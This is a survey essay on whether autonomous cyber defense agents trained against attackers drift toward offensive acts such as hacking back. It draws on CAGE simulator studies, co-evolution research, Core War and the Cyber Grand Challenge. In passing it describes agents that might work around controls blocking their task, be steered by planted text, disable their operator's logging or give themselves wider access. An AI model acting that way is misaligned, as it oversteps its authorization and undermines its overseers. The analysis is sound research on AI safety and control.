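# Autonomous cyber defense agents and drift toward offensive behavior

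## What a cyber defense agent does and what would count as drift

An autonomous cyber defense agent is software that observes a computer network and chooses defensive actions, such as cutting off an infected machine, without a person approving each one. Interest in these agents has grown because intrusions now move faster than human analysts can respond. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026), a study of one such agent, cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike that put the average time attackers take to get from the first machine they enter to a second at 29 minutes, and the fastest recorded case at 27 seconds.

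Developers commonly train and test defense agents against simulated attackers, and many newer agents run on language models whose training text includes a good deal about how attacks work. This raises the concern that a defense agent might acquire an attacker's skills and habits, such as striking back, hiding, keeping a foothold, or entering machines that belong to other people. Testing whether this happens requires knowing what the agents ordinarily do and which departures from that would count as drift.

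### One intrusion, step by step

CAGE Challenge 2, a public contest run on a simulator called CybORG, uses a company network of thirteen machines. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2024) describes the layout: five office computers, three business servers alongside a defender's workstation, and three computers and a server that run the company's operations. The attacker, or red agent, starts with full control of one office computer and, as *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) explains, aims to reach the operational server and degrade its service. The defender, or blue agent, tries to prevent this while keeping the network usable. Each side takes one action per time step.

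The attacker begins by mapping nearby machines and the services they run. When the attacker compromises an office computer, the blue agent receives only traces of this, such as an odd connection or an unfamiliar process. The blue agent can monitor connections and processes across the network or analyze the files on a single machine. It can also deploy a decoy, a fake service meant only to attract intruders.

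Next the attacker tries to break into a business server with an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to gain entry. Decoys matter most at this point. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied two of the contest's leading entries and found that decoys blocked up to 94 percent of the exploits that would have given the attacker privileged access immediately.

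An exploit that succeeds usually gives the attacker only an ordinary user's rights, and the blue agent can then remove the intruder by ending the malicious processes. Once the attacker has escalated to privileged access, removal no longer works, and the agent has to restore the machine to a known clean state. The contest's scoring penalizes restoring because it interrupts whatever the machine was doing. The agents in the study generally cleared an intruder within one or two time steps, but 65 to 70 percent of their restores were on machines where removal would have been enough.

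Some test environments let a defense agent isolate a machine by cutting its network connection so that an intruder cannot spread from it, though CAGE Challenge 2 does not. On the live test networks that Boboila and colleagues used, one attacker arrived with stolen administrator credentials, copied the network's store of password data, and headed for a finance workstation holding five planted files. The copying closely resembled routine synchronization between servers, and a rule-based responder let it pass. The responder then tried to close a session on the workstation, but none existed, and the attacker had all five files within six minutes. A language-model agent flagged the copying as suspicious because of where it came from, advised staff to change the credential, and isolated the workstation before the attacker got any files.

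### Agents that learn from reward and agents that run on language models

*COHORT* (2026) lists several designs for defense agents, including scripts that run a fixed sequence of actions and planners that work one out from a model of the network. Most current research concerns reinforcement learning agents and agents that run on language models.

Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, set out the reinforcement learning version after a workshop with 25 specialists. At each step the agent picks an action and gets back an observation of the network and a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that links observations to actions. Training adjusts the policy, over many simulated intrusions, toward whatever earns the highest total reward:

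G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The workshop paper gives sample values of −2 when a machine is compromised, −1 for restoring one and +0.1 for doing nothing. Suppose the −2 recurs at every step and γ is 1. Doing nothing for five steps with one compromised machine then totals −9.5. Restoring it at once and doing nothing for the other four steps totals −0.6, if the restore works immediately. Over thousands of games, differences like this push the policy toward restoring early. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, trained each agent for 500,000 steps in games of 200 steps, or 2,500 games.

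Their paper also gives the reward for a version of CAGE Challenge 2:

r = −0.1(H − 1) − S − B − 10I

H is the number of ordinary machines the attacker holds and S the number of servers. B equals 1 if the defender restored a machine in that step, and I equals 1 if the attacker carried out its final, damaging action. The best possible score is zero. No term in the score depends on who owns a machine or what the owner permits. The trained agent stays on its own network because none of the 178 actions in its action set, the complete list of actions it can choose from, reaches any other network.

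A language-model agent needs no training on the network. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave each model a standing prompt that cast it as a cybersecurity expert, defined the available actions and showed sample answers. At every step, a program turned the simulator's data into text, and the model returned one action with a reason for it. The program treated any answer it could not parse as doing nothing. The prompt's wording mattered, since one model interpreted "Remove" as disconnecting the machine until the prompt defined it.

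Reinforcement learning produces fast agents, but their reasons are hard to interpret and their skill is tied to the network they trained on. In *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026) had to retrain their reinforcement-learning agents for networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 machines, while a single unmodified language model held the attacker's successful moves between machines to about 1 percent of steps on all three. Language models are slower (about 100 times slower in the 2025 experiments by Castro and colleagues, which used small models of that period), but they give reasons and carry general knowledge from one network to the next. That knowledge includes attack techniques, so a language-model agent has some grasp of offense before it is deployed, whereas a reinforcement learner that starts from nothing has only the habits that its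 reward, opponent and action set produce.

### Three tests for offensive behavior

Security writers use the term "active defense" for measures that go beyond passive protection, but they disagree about where it stops. *Into the Gray Zone* (2016), a task force report from George Washington University's Center for Cyber and Homeland Security, places active defense between passive defense and offense and says the term is "not synonymous with 'hacking back.'" Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, uses both terms for offensive operations, typically on someone else's network. Because the term is disputed, three tests are more useful for identifying drift.

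The ownership test concerns whose machine the action touches. The authorization test concerns whether that machine's owner has permitted the action. The effect test concerns what the action does there. Behavior is offensive when it accesses, alters or disrupts a system without its owner's authorization, or defeats the system's security controls. Motive makes no difference. Five actions that a defense agent might take show how the tests work:

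| Action | Machine touched | Owner's authorization | Effect | Offensive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an address | The company's own firewall | Yes | Traffic from that address stops at the company's boundary | No |
| Running a decoy server | The company's own server | Yes | The intruder loses time and becomes visible | No |
| Planting a tracking file that reports home | Whichever machine opens the stolen file | No | The file sends back a location, sometimes more | Disputed |
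| Deleting stolen data on the thief's server | The thief's | No | The server's contents change | Yes |
| Disabling a third party's hijacked machine | An uninvolved owner's | No | The machine stops working for its owner | Yes |

The tracking file, or beacon, is hard to classify. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back*, which sorts eight tactics by their likely status under American law, rates beacons "likely impermissible" for a company acting alone because they monitor the attacker beyond the company's own systems. It also notes a possible defense, that the thief carried the file away and the company sent it no commands afterwards. In Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*, the lawyer John Carlin places beacons in a "grayer area" and says that using one to cause damage looks more like a traditional hack-back, meaning entry into or disruption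 of an outside machine in response to an attack. Under the effect test, a file that gathers data from the outside machine or changes anything on it is offensive. If the file only signals its location, the intrusion seems to me too small for the test to classify it either way.

Deleting stolen data from an outside server is offensive because the company doesn't own the server, even though the data belonged to it. The same distinction applies to encryption. Aspen Digital considers it permissible for a tool to encrypt a company's files on the company's own systems as a thief takes them. The Carnegie Endowment describes a more aggressive tool that encrypts the stolen data on the attacker's computer. Both tools leave the thief with unreadable files, but only the second acts on someone else's machine.

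Active defense also includes milder and more aggressive measures. At the mild end, companies record all traffic on their own networks. In the middle, investigators pose as customers on criminal forums, and defenders set up sinkholes, which divert malicious traffic to servers the defenders control. At the aggressive end, defenders flood an attacker's network with traffic to knock it offline. An automated system that does this may hit another victim instead of the attacker, because attackers often work through rented cloud servers and hijacked home routers.

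A court or government can make an offensive operation legal without the consent of the machine's owner. In 2013 Microsoft, working with the FBI under a court's seizure warrant, helped disrupt roughly 1,400 botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to 'Hack Back'* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum of August 12, 2026, that created a program for companies to take such action.

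An agent can also behave offensively within its operator's own systems. If it switched off the operator's logging or gave itself wider access rights, it would be defeating security controls on a machine it had permission to protect. Plain error is different from offensive behavior. When Boboila and colleagues fed raw logs to a language model in a trial run that carried out none of its choices, 313 of the 469 actions it chose would have isolated the defender's own machine. That would have wrecked the defense, but the operator had made isolation available to the model and controlled the machine.

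### Capability, propensity, conduct and drift

Capability is what an agent can do, propensity is how readily it does it when able, and conduct is what it did. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result in which agents running on GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of a set of publicly known flaws when given the published descriptions. That result measures capability, not how often a defense agent using the same model would attack anyone while guarding a network. A log with no attacks is also weak evidence of low propensity, because the agent may have had no outward actions available. Hicks and colleagues write that the action space, the set of actions available to an agent, "fundamentally defines an agent's capabilities". A language model may know a lot about attacks while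 the agent built on it can only isolate machines and revoke credentials.

Drift is a move toward offensive behavior that the designers did not specify, so offense that was designed into a system does not count. The systems in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest run by the American defense research agency DARPA, attacked their rivals' software because their builders designed them to. According to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, the US cyber strategy of March 2026 pledges to use AI agents for network "defense and disruption". An agent built for disruption has not drifted when it disrupts its assigned target. *When AI Runs the Operations* uses "drift" more loosely, for any departure from intended objectives, which would include a defensive agent that only became less active.

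It can be hard to establish what an agent's designers intended. If they give it a general command line and tell it to stop the attacker, and it enters an outside server, they neither asked for that nor ruled it out. If a written mandate limited the agent to the company's own network, entering the server would be drift. Without one, the fault may lie in the specification.

Detecting drift also requires a baseline, because a single observation of an agent can't show change. Scores make a poor baseline. The two contest entries that Claypoole and colleagues compared earned similar totals against the same attackers, yet one relied on decoys while about 56 percent of the other's actions were attempts at removal. A change that large between two versions of one agent could go unnoticed if only scores were compared. Hicks and colleagues recommend examining where an agent acts and how its choices are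 distributed. Recording this on fixed scenarios before and after retraining would provide a baseline. For a language-model agent, the baseline would also have to specify the model, the prompt and any stored memory, as the confusion over "Remove" suggests.

Comparing an agent with an earlier version of itself is not always enough to identify drift. In another of the *BlueSTAR* trials, an attacker whose session had ended came back using the same stolen credential. The language-model agent, which kept a memory of past responses, escalated to isolating the server that checks users' identities. This was harsher than its behavior minutes before, but its designers had given it the memory so that it would escalate when a response failed. Telling this escalation apart from drift requires knowing the agent's stated mandate.

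Drift could arise by several routes:

- Training against an opponent that attacks, and learns, may teach a defender to use the opponent's methods.
- A scoring rule that rewards stopping intruders and omits the limits on how may make overreach the best-scoring policy.
- Deliberate instruction in offensive skills may affect how a model behaves on tasks where its developers wanted only defense.
- At run time, an agent may work around a control that blocks its task, or an attacker may steer it with planted text.
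- Tools that designers supply for retaliation may act on targets, or at moments, that the designers did not foresee.

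## Training a defender against a learning attacker

Defense agents that train against one scripted attacker often fail when the attacker's behavior changes, so Hicks and colleagues recommend training attackers and defenders against each other where feasible. This exposes a defender to many kinds of attack before deployment. If defenders pick up habits from attackers, the effect should be easiest to find in this kind of training.

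### The co-evolution loop

Co-evolution means improving attackers and defenders together or in alternation, and judging each side by its results against the other. O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security*, describe a common version. The algorithm keeps two populations, one of attack strategies and one of defense strategies. Each member is a small program or a list of settings, and the first members are random. A generation then has four steps:

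1. **Matches.** The algorithm pairs attackers with defenders and plays out each pairing on a simulated network. With N members on each side, pairing everyone with everyone takes N² matches. Giving each member a single opponent takes only N, but the results then depend more on the draw.
2. **Payoffs.** Each match produces a score, and the algorithm combines a member's scores into one number, its fitness. This can be the average, or the worst result if the designers want defenders that hold up in bad cases.
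3. **Selection.** Members with higher fitness are more likely to become parents.
4. **Variation.** Random changes to a parent, and exchanges of parts between two parents, produce new members.

In the alternating form, the attackers go through these steps against the current defenders, and the best new attacker replaces the worst old one if it scores better. The defenders then do the same against the updated attackers.

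Programs exchange parts only within their own population, so no piece of an attack program ever passes into a defense program. The attackers affect the defenders only through the scores. A defender could still arrive at an attacker's methods, but it would have to assemble them from the building blocks its own designers supplied. Games in which both players have the same moves typically use a single population, where a tactic that works for one player is available to all.

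### A game in which neither side improves

Many of these contests are zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. If L(a, d) is the defender's score when attack a meets defense d, the attacker's score is −L(a, d). The attacker's best response to a defense d is the attack that minimizes L(a, d), and the defender's best response to an attack a is the defense that maximizes it. In best-response dynamics, the two sides take turns switching to the best response to the other's current strategy.

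Suppose a network has two servers, A and B, and the defender can guard only one at a time. An attack on a guarded server fails and an attack on an unguarded one succeeds. The defender's scores are:

| | Attacker targets A | Attacker targets B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards A | 1 | −1 |
| Defender guards B | −1 | 1 |

If the defender starts by guarding A, the attacker's best response is to target B, and the defender scores −1. The defender then switches to guarding B and scores 1. The attacker switches to A, which returns the defender's score to −1, and the defender switches back to A and scores 1. The attacker then targets B again, and the cycle repeats. Each switch gains 2 points for the side that makes it, but the defender's score averages 0 over each cycle, and neither side gets better at the game.

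The defender could end the chase by choosing at random whether to guard A or B. If it guards A with probability p, its average score is 2p − 1 against an attack on A and 1 − 2p against an attack on B. At p = ½ both scores are 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching targets. If each side responds only to the other's latest choice, however, they do not settle at p = ½.

The defender never strikes back at the attacker, however long this game runs, because the table lists only two defender actions and neither is a counterattack.

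O'Reilly and colleagues list cycling among several known failures of co-evolution. One side may also become so strong that the other gets no useful signal about how to improve. A strategy may beat some opponents while neglecting the rest, or lose an ability it once had. A common remedy is to keep an archive of past opponents that new members must also face. In *Coevolutionary Modeling of Cyber Attack Patterns and Mitigations Using Public Datasets*, Shlapentokh-Rothman, Kelly and colleagues (2021) found that the defenders' rule for choosing which attacks to answer, such as concentrating on the most recent ones, also changed which attacks and countermeasures came to dominate.

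### Early systems: RIVALS and CANDLES

O'Reilly and colleagues built the RIVALS framework and applied it to three kinds of attack. In the first, attackers disable servers on a peer-to-peer network, and defenders choose among three ways of routing traffic. In the second, malware spreads through a segmented network, and defenders decide where to place important devices and how sensitive to make the monitoring. In the third, attackers scan a network, and defenders arrange decoys and subnets to mislead them. The attackers in the malware scenario produced strong attack patterns that the researchers had not identified beforehand. The defenders in the scanning scenario found settings that made them significantly better at detecting scans. Both sides found strategies their designers had not specified, but the defenders' strategies were new arrangements of their own network.

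*Coevolutionary Agent-Based Network Defense Lightweight Event System (CANDLES)* (Rush, 2015) describes a second system. Its attackers choose targets, reconnaissance techniques and exploits. Its defenders choose detection systems, countermeasures and the alarm level at which they shut down a machine. An attacker's profit is the amount of information it takes. A defender loses points for that profit and for its own costs, including the work lost when it shuts down machines, so the game is not quite zero-sum. Each population had 100 members and evolved for 100 generations, and each member faced ten opponents five times.

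The sixteen experiments varied whether each side began weak or strong and whether it could evolve. In ten of them, little or nothing evolved. Four of the ten had both sides frozen by design, but the other six show the loss of signal that O'Reilly and colleagues describe. Attackers that began with no working techniques gave the defenders nothing to respond to, and near-perfect defenders never let a weak attacker gain a foothold to build on. When both sides began weak and both could evolve, the defenders, which could use only detection, countermeasures and shutdowns, eventually became strong enough that the attackers had trouble keeping up.

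### What a CAGE defender can do

Much of the later work uses CybORG, the simulator used for the intrusion described earlier. CybORG represents a network as a set of states that agents change in discrete steps. Each action has preconditions and effects. The CAGE challenges, a series of public contests, run on CybORG.

The blue agent in CAGE Challenge 2 has the defensive moves already described, including seven kinds of decoy. Its action set pairs each move with the machines it can apply to, so a larger network adds entries but no new kinds of move. In the version Mujtaba and colleagues used, the set grows from 178 entries on a network of 16 machines to 673 on one of 61.

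Under the formula given earlier, the defender loses 1.2 points per step when the attacker holds its starting machine, two more office computers and one server. If the attacker also carries out its final, damaging action, the loss rises to 11.2.

If the defender were given an action that disabled the attacker's own computer, the reward formula would include no penalty for using it. If the action ended the attack, it would save the defender up to 11.2 points at every remaining step, whereas the defender loses a point for a restore and the attacker can still come back. Training on this reward would push the agent toward hacking back as soon as the action became available.

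The actual agent has no such action, and training cannot add one. A policy π gives each action a in the set A a probability, depending on the observation o, and these probabilities add up to one:

Σ π(a | o) = 1, summed over every a in A

Training shifts probability among the actions in the action set A, as does the method that Mujtaba and colleagues use to adjust an agent's choices after training. An action outside A always has probability zero, however the attacker behaves. The simulation also includes only the company's own network, so the defender has no outside systems to attack.

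### Both sides learning on CAGE Challenge 4

CAGE Challenge 4 comes closer to giving the attacker a base of its own. Five blue agents defend separate zones of a military network, while the red side always keeps a foothold in a contractor's network that has no blue agent. The blue agents have the actions from Challenge 2 and can also block and allow traffic between zones. Red's actions include searching for machines, exploiting them, gaining higher privileges, degrading services and spotting decoys. The only action both sides share is Sleep, which does nothing. The blue team also loses points when ordinary users cannot do their work, even if a blue agent's own action stopped them.

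The contest trains only the blue team, the defender. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (Hemberg, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended it so that the red team, the attacker, could learn too. The study compared two setups, one in which a single side trained against a scripted opponent and one in which both sides trained together. It used populations of ten, at least 20 generations, six trials and games of 75 steps. When both sides learned, each member of one population played every member of the other.

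The initial random populations contained a blue team that got the best possible score, zero, against the scripted attacker. This suggests that the attacker was easy to beat and that a perfect score against it is weak evidence of a defender's skill. When both sides learned, the best scores were lower for both teams, and results fluctuated from one generation to the next. The researchers did not test the evolved teams on opponents or networks from outside the training, so the study does not show that co-evolution produces better defenders.

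In one variant, the researchers had a language model rewrite the agents' code instead of changing it at random. With a bare prompt, the model tended to insert functions that did not exist. Prompts that included the permitted grammar and told the model to consider itself a security expert produced sensible code, though 8 percent of GPT-3.5's rewrites were still invalid. A language model can propose actions that no designer listed, but the simulator cannot run them.

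### When the attacker gains new abilities

*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) adds two attacker actions to CAGE Challenge 2 and leaves the defender's actions unchanged. One floods a machine with traffic, which can disrupt its services and distract the defender. The other is a stealthier exploit that routine monitoring catches 10 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the ordinary exploit.

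The researchers first had to train attackers to use these actions well, because nobody knew in advance how best to use them. The contest's reward gave the attackers little guidance about progress, so the researchers wrote a second reward as a behavior tree, a diagram that breaks a task into ordered stages and tracks which are complete. In the scenarios with flooding, the attacker first earned reward for flooding at least three machines. It then earned more for moving from the office computers to a business server, for moving on to the operational server, and for repeatedly disrupting the service there.

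One of the defenders tested was KEEP, a recent agent designed to handle networks of different shapes. The table gives the share of steps in which the attacker disrupted the operational server, averaged over 1,000 games. The attackers trained on the staged reward also received their current stage as an input.

| Attacker's action set | Trained on contest reward | Trained on staged reward | Staged reward, after KEEP retrained |
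|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With flooding | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |
| With stealthy exploit | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| With both | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0 |

Retraining against the new attackers largely repaired the defense. With both new actions available, KEEP's average score rose from −894.1 to −39.7. Its scores fell slightly against the contest's two original scripted attackers, from −14.9 to −21.2 against one and from −16.8 to −18.8 against the other. The procedure stopped after each side had responded once, so an attacker retrained against the improved KEEP might have broken through again.

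The defender was retrained against an opponent that hid itself and flooded machines. It did not adopt either tactic, and could not have, because its own action set had not changed.

### Other simulators with the same limit

CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator, originally trained attackers without a learning defender. *Adversarial agent-learning for cybersecurity* (Shashkov, Hemberg and colleagues, 2023) added one and trained the two sides together. On a network of six machines, the attacker had 1,542 possible actions and the defender had seven: reimage one of the six machines (wipe it and return it to its original state) or do nothing. The defender's reward was the exact negative of the attacker's. Although this rewarded any harm to the attacker's position, the defender could learn only which machine to reimage and when. It also had to reimage sparingly, because the attacker won if too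 many machines were offline at once.

The same researchers built a simpler game, SNAPT, whose defender can try to detect an exploit or make a device harder to break into. The defenders in all these systems work on their own side only:

| System | Attacker's choices | Defender's choices |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE Challenge 2 | Search, exploit, gain privileges, disrupt the main service | Monitor, analyze, deploy decoys, remove, restore |
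| CAGE Challenge 4 | Similar, plus degrading services and spotting decoys | The same, plus blocking or allowing traffic |
| CyberBattleSim (Shashkov and colleagues) | Exploits and connections | Reimage a machine |
| SNAPT | Exploit a device within reach | Detect an exploit, secure a device |
| CANDLES | Reconnaissance, exploits | Detection, countermeasures, shutdown |
| RIVALS | Disable servers, spread malware, scan | Routing, device placement, monitoring, decoys |

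Hicks and colleagues say that the field usually uses short lists of high-level actions, such as scan, deny and restore. Simulators don't have to impose this limit, though. Yawning Titan, a deliberately abstract simulator developed with support from the British defense laboratory Dstl, lets researchers configure the types of action, so whether a defender there could act outside its network would depend on which actions they include.

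### Core War, where everyone has the same weapons

Core War, a programming game from 1984, has no separate attacker and defender roles. Players write programs, called warriors, in a simple assembly language. The game places them in one circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells with one instruction each, and runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. The memory does not distinguish code from data, so any warrior can overwrite any cell, including those holding its opponent. A warrior is out when all its processes have crashed.

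In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve warriors for this game. Each run began with one warrior. In the first round, the model wrote and modified warriors to find one that could beat the starting warrior. In each later round, it searched for one that could beat the champions of earlier rounds. To keep the search from settling too early on one approach, the algorithm kept the best warrior of each behavioral type, defined by how many parallel processes a warrior started and how much memory it touched.

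The payoff rewards both surviving and eliminating rivals. In a battle of T steps between N warriors, those still alive at each step split N/T points equally. In a two-warrior battle, each scores 1 point if both survive to the end. A warrior that crashes its opponent halfway through scores 1.5, because it receives all the points from then on. A warrior that only protects itself therefore cannot score more than 1 unless its opponent crashes for some other reason.

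The evolved programs learned tactics that this payoff rewards. The best performers started many parallel processes, which made them hard to kill because an opponent had to stop every one. Programs with few processes did better if they spread across more of the memory. One warrior combined two classic tactics, copying itself to new locations and scattering instructions that crash any program that executes them. Another beat 80 percent of the human-written warriors it faced. People worry that a defense agent might also learn to spread, survive removal and sabotage rivals.

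Training against an archive of past opponents reduced cycling, as the two-server game would suggest. Kumar and colleagues counted trios in which warrior A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and found 77 percent fewer when warriors trained against up to ten previous champions instead of only the latest one. Later warriors also did better against human-written programs they had not trained against. Across 96 separate runs, the warriors' results against those programs grew somewhat more alike, although their code did not. This tendency was weak and appeared only in statistics over many runs, but it suggests that repeated competition pushes programs toward a common way of winning, which in Core War includes attacking.

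### Does the training produce the offense?

The Core War study shows that evolution produces good attackers when every player can attack and attacking raises the score. On its own, it does not show that competition turns defenders into attackers, because Core War has no defenders. Replication and sabotage were established tactics long before the study, and its 96 runs started from human-written warriors. No one owns the memory cells either, so a warrior that overwrites its rival breaks no rule and crosses no boundary.

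The defenders in the CAGE experiments could not have attacked, because they had no actions that targeted systems outside their own network. The results show that restricting the action set is an effective barrier, but they don't test whether an agent would attack if it could.

Potteiger and colleagues varied their attackers' action set and reward separately, which allows a better test of what drives learned behavior. Against KEEP, attackers trained on the staged reward never disrupted the operational server with their original actions, but they disrupted it in 71 percent of steps when the stealthy exploit was added. Against CardiffUni, the winning entry in the original contest, the attackers kept their original actions, and changing only the reward raised their success from 3 percent to 65 percent. In both cases, training against a capable opponent produced effective attacks only when the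 attackers had an action that worked and a reward that led them to it. These agents were supposed to attack, so the results do not measure drift, but a defender trained by the same method should respond to its available actions and reward in the same way.

On this evidence, adversarial training produces offensive behavior only when the action set includes offensive actions and the reward favors them. A reward can favor offense without an explicit bonus for it. In CAGE, for example, omitting a penalty for hacking back would be enough.

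Researchers would settle whether training against a learning attacker makes a defender drift toward offense if they gave a blue agent one action that reaches outside its network, trained it against such an attacker, and counted how often it used the action with and without a penalty. None of the studies described here did this. Contests between systems that can both attack and defend come closer, but their designers intend the systems to attack.

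The conclusion also applies only to agents with a closed list of actions. An agent that can run any command in a terminal can do most of what an attacker can. If that agent runs on a language model, it also does not need to learn about attacks from an opponent.

### From the simulator to a real network

Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. One is the difference between the simulated network and a real one, including its users and attackers. The other comes from how designers turn the problem into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. Many simulators have agents take turns, while real attackers and defenders act at the same time. Some give the defender information that no monitoring tool could supply, such as a reliable list of compromised machines. Most start each game from a fresh network, although a real intruder may be inside a network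 for months before acting. An agent can learn to exploit these quirks and then behave unpredictably outside the simulator.

Dstl supported a program to train an agent in a simulator, PrimAITE, and move it to an environment of virtual machines and real hardware. Hicks and colleagues cite a report that this had some success but took significant engineering effort. The scores in the studies above, and any tactics the agents learned, may therefore not carry over outside their simulators.

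The barrier against hacking back may transfer to a real network better than the agent's skill, since it does not depend on an accurate simulation. If the software that carries out the agent's choices accepts only the listed actions, the agent is as limited on a real network as it was in training. But "restore machine 12" is harmless in a simulator where the defender owns every machine. On a real network, it runs with administrator rights on whatever computer the records list as machine 12. If the records are out of date and that computer now belongs to a contractor or another customer of the same cloud provider, the agent wipes someone else's machine with an action that everyone regarded as defensive.

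Developers also have reasons to give an agent more actions. Hicks and colleagues warn that a narrow or abstract action set can keep an agent from becoming effective enough for deployment. They recommend actions that match what human defenders do, with finer detail added as the simulation becomes more realistic. Human defenders mostly use command lines and administrative tools that can do far more than restore a machine. As an agent's actions come closer to theirs, its behavior depends less on what it is able to do and more on the rewards or instructions it is given about other people's machines.

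## Contests that score attack and defense together

None of the defenders trained on CybORG could attack, so those experiments could not show whether a defender would attack if it could. In attack/defense contests, an old format among human hackers, every team runs the same flawed software and has to protect its own copy while breaking into everyone else's. A machine built for such a contest needs both offensive and defensive skills, and the scoring rule determines how much each is worth.

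### The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge used this format without human players. More than 100 teams registered, and a qualifying event in 2015 reduced them to seven finalists. Their machines competed in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016, for a first prize of $2 million. According to DARPA's *Finalist Event Information*, the organizers enforced autonomy by cutting every connection between the machines and their builders beforehand and giving the machines no notice that the final had begun.

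The final ran for 96 rounds of at least five minutes each. The organizers introduced 82 services, usually with about 15 active at once. Each service was a small network program with at least one planted flaw, and teams did not receive its source code. The services ran on an operating system that was written for the contest and was far simpler than a commercial one.

Each machine had four jobs:

1. **Finding flaws.** The machines bombarded a program with altered inputs and watched for crashes, a technique called fuzzing. Fuzzing gets stuck at obstacles such as password checks. Symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for a value that leads deeper into the program, can get past them.
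2. **Attacking.** The machine tried to turn a crash into a "proof of vulnerability," an exploit that either took control of a rival's service in a prescribed way or read secret data from it.
3. **Patching.** The machine rewrote its own copy of the program so that exploits would fail.
4. **Choosing.** The machine decided which exploits and patches to submit, and when.

*Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) explains that the machines sent exploits and patches to the organizers, who ran them, so no machine connected directly to a rival. The organizers also gave every team's patched programs to all the other teams. All seven teams had agreed to this, so the attacks were authorized. The contest shows how a score that rewards attack affects a defender's behavior.

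### What the score paid for

DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* confirms that the score was a product of three terms. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, an account by the people who designed the scoring, define each term. In the final, a machine's score for one service in one round was:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch broke the program or made it noticeably slower or larger. Security was 2 if no rival's exploit worked against the service in that round, and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 + s/6, where s is how many of its six rivals the machine successfully exploited. The designers multiplied the three terms so that a team could not win by excelling at only one of them.

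Suppose a service stays in play for ten rounds, the guaranteed minimum, and one team installs a perfect patch but never attacks. Installing a patch set availability to 0 for one round, so the team scores nothing in that round and 200 in each of the other nine, for a total of 1,800. If the team also has an exploit that works against three of its six rivals in those nine rounds, it scores 300 in each, or 2,700 in total. An exploit that works against all six raises the total to 3,600, double what defense alone earns. A successful attack also lowers the victim's score for that service in that round, for example from 200 points to 100.

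Patching also loses a team points. If nobody would have attacked the service, the team that only defends would have scored 2,000 without patching, so it loses 200 points by patching. A team beating three rivals loses 300, because scoring zero for the round also removes its attack points.

The qualifying event had used the same product with a different test of security, and the difference changed which strategies paid. Price and colleagues worked out the scores for one service, leaving out the factor of 100 and assuming that any patch or exploit is perfect:

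| Strategy | Qualifying event | Final, against one idle rival | The idle rival's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend and attack | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Defend only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Attack only | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the qualifying event, the organizers tested every program against attacks that its own writers had supplied, and a team that stopped none of them scored zero. In the final, only rivals' attacks counted, so a team that attacked without defending could earn the maximum score instead of zero. Defending earned no more than doing nothing unless a rival attacked.

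Rivals exploited only 20 of the 82 services. In *The Only Winning Move* (2016), a security researcher writing as fuzyll used DARPA's round-by-round data to calculate that a machine that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points, enough for third place and $750,000. Shellphish's estimate is 255,678, which would also have placed third. It is lower because Shellphish counted a service as broken in every round after the first successful attack on it.

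### How Mayhem and Mechanical Phish played

Shellphish's account of all seven machines shows that their final scores only loosely followed the number of flags they earned, the contest's tokens for successful attacks.

| Machine (team) | Final score | Flags captured | Rival services exploited | Own services compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | 270,042 | 187 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra (TECHx) | 262,036 | 214 | 4 | 14 |
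| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 | 402 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus (DeepRed) | 251,759 | 265 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica (CodeJitsu) | 247,534 | 392 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima (CSDS) | 246,437 | 22 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy (Disekt) | 236,248 | 210 | 6 | 17 |

Mechanical Phish captured the most flags and had the fewest services compromised, yet finished third. Jima captured 22 flags and finished only about 8,000 points behind it. The runner-up ranked first in security and second in availability but fourth in attack, according to *Xandra*, its developers' account.

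Mayhem's builders put much of their effort into deciding when not to patch. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018), written by the team's leader, reports that Mayhem began by generating tests of a program's normal behavior. It then produced several candidate defenses. Some were general hardening that made any flaw harder to exploit, and others repaired a specific flaw it had found. Mayhem replayed the tests on each candidate to measure any loss of speed or function. If a patch slowed the program by more than 5 percent, Mayhem might keep the original, flawed version unless there was reason to suspect an attack.

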